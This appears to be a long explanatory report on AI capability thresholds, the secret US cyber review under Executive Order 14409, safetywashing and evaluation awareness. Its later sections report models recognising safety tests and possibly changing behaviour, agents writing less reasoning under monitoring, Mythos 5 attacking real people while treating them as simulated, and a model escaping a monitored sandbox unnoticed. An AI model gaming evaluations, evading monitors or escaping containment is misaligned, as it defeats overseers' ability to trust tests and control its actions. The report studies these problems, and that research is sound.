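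Publishing the questions lets people see the political judgments in them. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic can object to a particular pair of prompts or run the test with a different grader. Under GSA's draft, a supplier would see the government's questions only after losing a dispute or while facing a penalty. Secrecy makes it harder to train for a test, which may justify it in mathematics, where experts broadly agree on what a correct answer is. But the main disagreement in politics is often about whether the expected answer is fair, and outsiders can't judge that without seeing the answer. Testers could publish their grading rules and a large sample of questions, keep the rest private, and release old questions as they replace them.

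It is hard to test every company's models the same way. Chinese companies write their own question banks, so a 96 percent score at one company may be a weaker result than 92 percent at another. OpenAI compared only its own models. CAISI gave Chinese and American models the same questions, but a fair comparison of state influence would also need questions, in several languages, on topics where the US government has an official position.

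A test that met all three conditions would still measure only what its designers had defined. If China published every question and graded every company the same way, its test might measure conformity with party doctrine very well. But a hospital in another country could learn little from the political part of the score about whether the model was safe for its patients.

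## How a score comes to decide which models the state reviews

A threshold is the point on a scale at which a rule starts to apply. It gives a metric legal or practical force, because a developer whose model lands just above it faces duties or delays that the developer of a nearly identical model just below it avoids. Officials who choose the metric and the threshold therefore also choose which companies they will deal with. The first AI thresholds were based on how much computing a developer used to train a model. In June 2026 the US government began to set one based on how well a model can hack, and it has kept the test, the threshold and the rules secret.

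### Training compute as a threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

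US President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same 10^26 threshold in its law on frontier models later that year.

Regulators chose compute largely because a developer can calculate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb is

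C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European line. With twice as much text it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and is above it.

Compute on this scale is also hard to hide. To reach 10^26 operations, a company would have to run about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months, so the threshold excludes universities and most start-ups. Counting operations doesn't require anyone to write a test, and a model can't lower the count by underperforming on purpose. For years, models trained with more compute had tended to be more capable.

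Compute measures what went into training a model, and developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V3, released at the end of 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 was the better model, yet only GPT-4 was above the European threshold.

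### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Outsiders may therefore misjudge which models exceed a compute threshold, even though developers can easily calculate the figure.

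In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that many of the models had used "considerably less", and that the figures included reinforcement learning and other later training. Another user replied that "most" still allows for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. A 10^26 threshold may therefore cover the company's most powerful models while missing others that were at the frontier when they came out.

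A fixed compute threshold also lets increasingly capable models avoid review each year. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, so a regulator that wants to keep covering models of that ability must lower the threshold to an eighth of its old value. Each reduction may also cover more models that are ordinary by then.

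BackslashN feared that this would undermine proposals for international agreements, many of which rely on monitoring large computing centres. Kaplan's figures don't fully support that conclusion, because they describe finished models. Finding an efficient training method can take many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on a company's total research computing could therefore work better than a limit on each model. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for such a limit.

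OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. People often convert loss to perplexity by raising e to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is equivalent to choosing the next token from about seven equally likely options. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability if one developer later trained its model to hack. A government worried about hacking therefore has good reason to test for it directly.

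### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The officials came from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government) and the agency that protects American infrastructure from cyberattacks.

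The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding about a particular model, but the director makes the final decision on at least one of them. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role, through its standards agency NIST.

The order does not specify which hacking tasks to use or what score to require, and those choices could determine which companies it affects. In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, for example, a threshold of 60 percent would have covered only OpenAI's GPT-5 on one hacking test, Cybench, but both GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the other, CVE-Bench. Because the order mentions only cyber capabilities, it would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

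The officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes this as a preview before the public release. But under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they can have it before everyone else. A public launch could come much more than 30 days after the government gets access. The review might cause no delay if it overlaps with the developer's own testing.

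Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Another clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would have to sue under some other law.

### The halt to CAISI's reports and the first restrictions

A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was taking closer control of CAISI. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the administration had told the unit to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The account came from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

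On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter requiring the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

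OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

On the day of OpenAI's limited release, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and companies that build tests. He also argued that publication helped the United States compete with China, and pointed out that CAISI's public reports, such as its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, had compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security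 flaws in DeepSeek's software. Budd did not oppose a classified test, and he praised the NSA's expertise.

Despite the halt, CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July and later, with its British counterpart, one of Kimi K3's hacking skills. Both are Chinese models. If the administration allows reports on Chinese models but not on American ones, customers will get official warnings about only one country's products, even if each report is accurate. By November, the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The Associated Press story, which PBS News also ran as *AP sources* (2026), reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

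### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start to use it. More than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, sent representatives to a closed meeting the next day to go through it. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), so it was unclear whether the text was final.

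One important rule that did become public would limit the review to closed models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. The exemption suits Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had campaigned together against early restrictions on open models. It is harder to justify on security grounds, because a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind closed ones, so an ability that the government reviews in a closed model could soon appear in an open one without review.

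Before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria for evaluating models and its reasons for restricting Anthropic's. They wanted clear rules instead of changing instructions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said a company could hardly refuse to cooperate once the White House decided its model was a security risk.

### The lawsuit over the framework

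Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury on 1 September. The complaint, quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, describes "a secret de facto regulatory regime". In Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the organization supports rigorous testing but objects that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, and to whom, without outside oversight.

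The government first produced 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in the newsletter post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records had revealed the framework "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies in a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the system. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement in September.

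The government had to supply a list describing what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the list's contents.

| Record | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
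| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

Officials sent the earliest message the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the date on the framework, so they were approving early users before the written rules were finished. The only record the government cited on its legal authority was the draft order.

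In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal. Even if Protect Democracy wins, the public may not learn where the threshold is, because the NSA is not a defendant and the narrowed request does not ask for the benchmark or its results.

### Reports that the NSA slows unreleased models

The government may also be going beyond the order. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it was unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several". He compared the arrangement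 to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of how the government and companies had handled the encryption problem.

Some of this has public support. The day before, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The claim about rejected models has less support, because VandeHei named neither his sources nor the models. It may refer partly to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which were already known to be restricted.

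The NSA disputed the reports two days later, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Other officials could still have asked for a pause, since VandeHei attributed the request to the administration as a whole. If his account is right, officials can ask a company to pause research before there is a model to test, so a model's score does not always decide when the state steps in.

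### What a lab gains by staying just below a line

Suppose a lab expects a new model to earn $5 million a day for 200 days, or $1 billion in total, before a better model replaces it. A review that delays the launch by 30 days would cost the lab $150 million in sales. If the model is just above the score that triggers a review, the lab might get below it by removing some hacking skill. If that makes the product slightly worse and reduces sales by 4 percent, or $40 million, the lab earns $110 million more by avoiding the review. If the model is so far above that score that getting below it would cost 30 percent of sales, or $300 million, the lab does better to accept the review.

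A lab gains by scoring below the review threshold if the share of sales it gives up to do so is smaller than the delay divided by the model's selling life. Here that is 30/200, or 15 percent. A review that runs alongside the lab's own tests causes no delay, so it removes this incentive. Selling early access to trusted partners would also reduce the sales lost to the delay. Some labs might even want the government to designate their model, since the label would advertise how powerful it is.

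The lab can stay under a compute threshold by training a little less. If a model's loss falls with about the 0.05 power of compute, as early research on language models suggested, cutting compute by 10 percent raises the loss by only about half a percent. The lab can also let the model work longer on each answer after release, and a threshold on training compute does not count that work. If smaller models really are less dangerous, training less is what the regulator wanted rather than gaming, but a cut this small would hardly change the danger.

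When state review depends on a test score, a lab can lower its model's score by trying less hard to bring out the model's abilities. Researchers call this effort elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, because better prompts, tools and supporting software raise the same model's scores. The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each hacking task on a single attempt, it scores about 20 percent with one attempt per task. With ten independent attempts, its chance of solving each task at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. A lab could honestly report either figure, but if the state reviewed only models that scored above 50 percent, the model would be reviewed only if the lab reported the higher one.

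Under Executive Order 14409, the government can run the test itself, which limits this problem once the government has the model. But the developer decides whether to come forward, and a low score in its own tests gives it a reason not to.

A company can also split a product, for example by selling a general model and a separate set of hacking tools. Neither would reach the threshold alone, but a customer could combine them. Westover and Sheffield expect similar behaviour under their proposed compute limit. They want the definition to hold up even if companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to stay outside it, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. A company could also avoid review by using the exemption for open-weight models, but it would be giving away a model it could have sold.

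These are predictions from incentives, and proving that a lab had acted on those incentives would take training records or internal test results. Kaplan's figures don't prove it, because a lab that wanted to avoid a 10^26 threshold would have reason to stop just short of it, and many Claude models used considerably less compute. More efficient training explains that better. In the best-known cases of 2026, the labs also disclosed their models' abilities. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it. Labs may disclose less if they conclude that these disclosures led to the restrictions.

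### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Keeping the tasks and the required score secret makes it harder for a lab to stay just below that score on purpose, because the lab can't train on the tasks and doesn't know what score to aim for. It could still estimate the required score by submitting several versions of a model and noting which ones the government designates. Publishing a realistic hacking test could also be dangerous, because the test may contain working attacks on software that hospitals and banks use.

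The drawback is that outsiders can't find mistakes like the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. Even a sound test would misclassify some models near the threshold, and the public would never know. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the threshold is 50 percent. A model with a true success rate of 53 percent would score below 50 about a quarter of the time.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, gives the hypothetical example of a president letting one party's national committee use a powerful new model before an election but not the other's. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. The think tank does not show that either has happened, though the administration has been in a legal fight with Anthropic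 over military contracts since February. At the World Bank, investigators found emails about raising China's rank only after staff reported altered data. Officials who can keep both their rules and their decisions secret have even less reason to expect to be caught.

The case for secrecy is strong for the test's tasks and reasonable for the exact score, but much weaker for the rules. The government could publish who decides, how long a review may take, how a company can object and what legal authority it relies on without helping hackers. It could also name the models it has designated once they are on sale. The companies at the August meeting saw the framework, so the secrecy mainly affects the public, Congress, and any developer that wasn't there.

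### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the government has created the equivalent of a licensing requirement for frontier models, though he concedes that no single step did this. In his account, the export controls on Anthropic served as a warning to other companies, OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and the later approval of its full launch established a practice. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the national security law publication Lawfare, Conner adds that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

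The view extends beyond the administration's opponents. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the order as a de facto system of involuntary licensing. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and regarded the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The order's own clause on licensing counts against this, but it limits only what that section of the order authorizes. Just Security, an online law journal, argued in June that the administration would in any case have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to impose a licence lawfully, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, it used export controls, a separate power. The order can therefore be voluntary on paper while a company that ignores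 a request has good reason to fear what another department might do.

If a developer released a covered model without offering it for review and suffered no consequences, that would be the clearest sign that approval isn't required, but there is no known case of this. The June cases show that the government can stop a launch, but they don't establish that every leading model now needs approval, because they came before the framework was finished and each lasted less than three weeks. VandeHei's report of several rejected models would be strong evidence of such a requirement if confirmed.

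Developers have less protection in one respect than under an ordinary licensing law, which usually lets applicants read the standard, get a decision with reasons and appeal against it. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict dangerous models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, according to 高, while OpenAI wants a single federal standard that would replace state laws. Google prefers an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the government, to check voluntary audits.

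## How safety scores can rise without safety

The hacking test under Executive Order 14409 measures what a model can do. Developers also publish safety scores, which are meant to show how a model behaves, such as whether it deceives people or goes beyond its instructions. These scores can improve without the model becoming safer, because it has become more capable or has recognized the test, and a developer can leave out bad results. Safety tests can also restrain a company. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model that had done poorly on them.

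### Safety tests that measure capability

Safetywashing means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined which safety benchmarks make this possible. Most of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

They began with a table of scores, with one row for each of 26 chat models and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

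Next they calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If z1 to z12 are a model's rescaled scores and w1 to w12 are the weights, whose squares add up to 1, then

capabilities score = w1z1 + w2z2 + … + w12z12

This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' results.

Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

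ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 100 percent if the rankings are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other.

The table applies the method to five invented models, using two capability tests and two safety tests. Higher scores on the safety tests mean safer answers.

| Model | Mathematics | General knowledge | Capabilities score | Avoiding misconceptions | Avoiding flattery |
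|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −2.06 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 60 | −0.85 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 0.50 | 55 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.35 | 60 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 2.06 | 75 | 70 |

Model C's mathematics score is average, so it standardizes to 0. Its knowledge score is 10 points above the average of 70, and the standard deviation is 14.1, so it standardizes to 10 / 14.1, or 0.71. When there are two tests whose scores rise together, both weights are 0.71, so C's capabilities score is 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.50.

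The misconceptions test ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, except that C and D are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. On the flattery test they add up to 24, so the correlation is −20 percent. If E's developer advertised its 75 on the misconceptions test as progress on safety, anyone could have predicted that result from E's mathematics score.

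Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The cutoff also makes statistical sense, because with 26 models a correlation below about 39 percent is hard to distinguish from zero. About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. The table shows some of these results.

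| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2 percent |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 percent |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7 percent |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning visitors' votes | 62.1 percent |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2 percent |
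| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 percent |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9 percent |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8 percent |

More capable models were better at recognizing moral considerations but more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability, while tests of what a model tends to do may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring how each benchmark's scores relate to capability. The results reflected poorly on ETHICS, a benchmark whose creation was led by Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last-named author.

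The study also gives an example of safetywashing by Google DeepMind. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has two kinds of question. The first kind lacks the information needed for an answer, so a model's guesses can reveal prejudice. The second kind supplies that information and tests reading comprehension. Google DeepMind reported scores on the second kind as a safety result, although they had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability.

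The scoring rule alone can determine whether a test measures capability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of this, averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence, while another is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.24 and the second gets a better score of 0.09, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Among the chat models, accuracy had a 95.5 percent correlation with Brier scores and a 20.1 percent correlation with a measure of calibration error alone.

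### Whether the correlation matters

A property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. A chatbot that knows more medicine gives fewer patients dangerous advice, even if its developer only trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents. But they argue that developers would improve these scores anyway, so researchers who want to make AI safer than it would otherwise be should work on something else. A hospital choosing a chatbot therefore needs the safety score itself, while a foundation funding safety research needs to know how far the score exceeds what the model's capability would predict.

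Supporters of alignment research also reply that a model in an unfamiliar situation might keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, and that this danger deserves attention regardless of current scores. Ren and colleagues answer that if such cases persist as models improve, benchmarks whose scores rise with capability fail to capture them. Their argument is good, but it counts more against the benchmarks than against the research.

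The correlations also don't prove that capability alone raises safety scores. Developers that can afford large models can also afford more safety training. The study's separate results for base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, partly address this. Among them, TruthfulQA still had a 69.7 percent correlation with capability. The range of models also matters, because the chat models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which was hundreds of times larger. A test that separates those two mainly by size could still reveal real differences between two leading models of similar ability.

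Later research, including Kearns's finding that model size seemed to dominate leaderboard results, supports the general concern but not a fixed relationship. Some safety properties have worsened as models improved. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people supervise AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. But in tests that followed a security incident with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 had. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disagreed about whether the models had been trained better or knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

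### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers often find signs of it in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. In 2025, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its "most aligned" model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Sonnet 4.5 was also far better than earlier models at noticing tests, so researchers struggled to tell whether it behaved well in general or only when it suspected a test.

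UK AISI found the clearest case so far in a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's report on the institute's findings of 2 December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this worries the institute because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, so people need to be able to see what the agents are doing.

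Chinese models also notice tests. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety testing lab in Singapore, published results from a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the scores for evaluation awareness:

| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness |
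|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80 percent |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60 percent |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu | 39 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17 percent |

Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier. Neo Research attributed the rise to their growing capabilities and V4 Pro's low score to its weaker reasoning, so the low score is not evidence that V4 Pro is more honest than Claude. China's registration tests for chatbots also assume that a model behaves the same way for inspectors as for customers.

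*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as only recognizing a test, whereas The Next Web describes these percentages as the share of cases in which a model recognized the test and changed its answers. Clement Neo, the lab's founder, told Chow that developers' tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour of a model once it gets deployed". Recognition could lead to that, but the percentages don't show that it has.

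### How to tell whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a model recognizes that it is being tested in 600 of 1,000 runs. It misbehaves in 12 of those runs, or 2 percent, and in 40 of the other 400, or 10 percent. The developer reports an overall rate of 5.2 percent. If the model rarely mistakes real work for a test, it could misbehave close to 10 percent of the time with customers. If it had misbehaved in about 5 percent of the runs in each group, recognizing the test would have made no visible difference.

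Even the gap between 2 and 10 percent would not prove that suspecting a test changes how a model behaves. Crude scenarios may be easier to recognize as tests and also less tempting. To separate these effects, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same, and they need enough runs in which it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in 96 percent of 1,000 runs, only 40 remain, and a 10 percent misbehavior rate would produce about four cases. Some of the 96 percent may be ordinary caution, though, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is.

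*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its propensity to do so. A model that never mentions a test may still be able to identify one when asked. Training a model to stop mentioning tests could therefore lower its measured awareness without reducing its ability to recognize them.

Anthropic has looked for awareness of testing in the model's internal activity as well as in its text. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35 percent for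 Mythos 5.1. This is stronger evidence of an effect than a remark in the chain of thought, but it does not show whether the choice was better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The 43 percent is also not comparable to UK AISI's 96 percent, which comes from a different test and requires only that the model considered the possibility of a test.

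OpenAI has more direct evidence that models react to supervision. When it told agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技. Having less reasoning to read makes the agents harder to supervise, though it doesn't mean they behaved worse.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model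 thought it was in a simulation. When a model suspects a test, a bad result is more informative than a good one, because a model on its best behaviour would have avoided it.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can also affect how its refusals should be counted. Another UK AISI experiment tested whether models could escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for models tested earlier. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 percent of all runs. If it refused out of principle, the 16 percent figure is the better guide to its behaviour. If it refused because it suspected a test, it might refuse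 less often in real work, and the 45 percent figure would matter more.

### What companies disclose about safety

Developers choose which safety results to publish, just as they do with capability scores. Most of these results appear in a system card, the report a developer releases with a new model. The developer usually designs the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough.

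Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected most to that last step. In one of Anthropic's tests for biological dangers, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below its next threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what number would have crossed it. If a threshold has no published number, a company can interpret almost any result as a pass. He disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model was also below a separate threshold for speeding up AI research, citing an outside estimate that AI was already making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster.

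Outside reviews help, but the company may control them too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that covers the danger of Claude pursuing harmful aims of its own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed a harsher review, the public might never have heard of it. METR expects different terms in future, after Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

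Details that readers can't check may also be wrong. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key part of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Few readers could have caught this themselves, and the company deserves credit for correcting it.

A developer can also decide whether to let a government test its model. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The institute then tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release. A missing result may reflect anything from a scheduling problem to the developer's fear of a bad result.

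### Outside grades for companies

The best-known attempt to grade AI developers from outside is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it also has a stake in how people judge the companies. It selects the indicators and gathers the evidence, and a panel of experts assigns the grades. The July 2026 edition used 37 indicators in six areas to grade nine companies. The three highest-ranked companies got the following grades:

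| Area | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− |

All three companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which concerns dangers to humanity as a whole. Anthropic got C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

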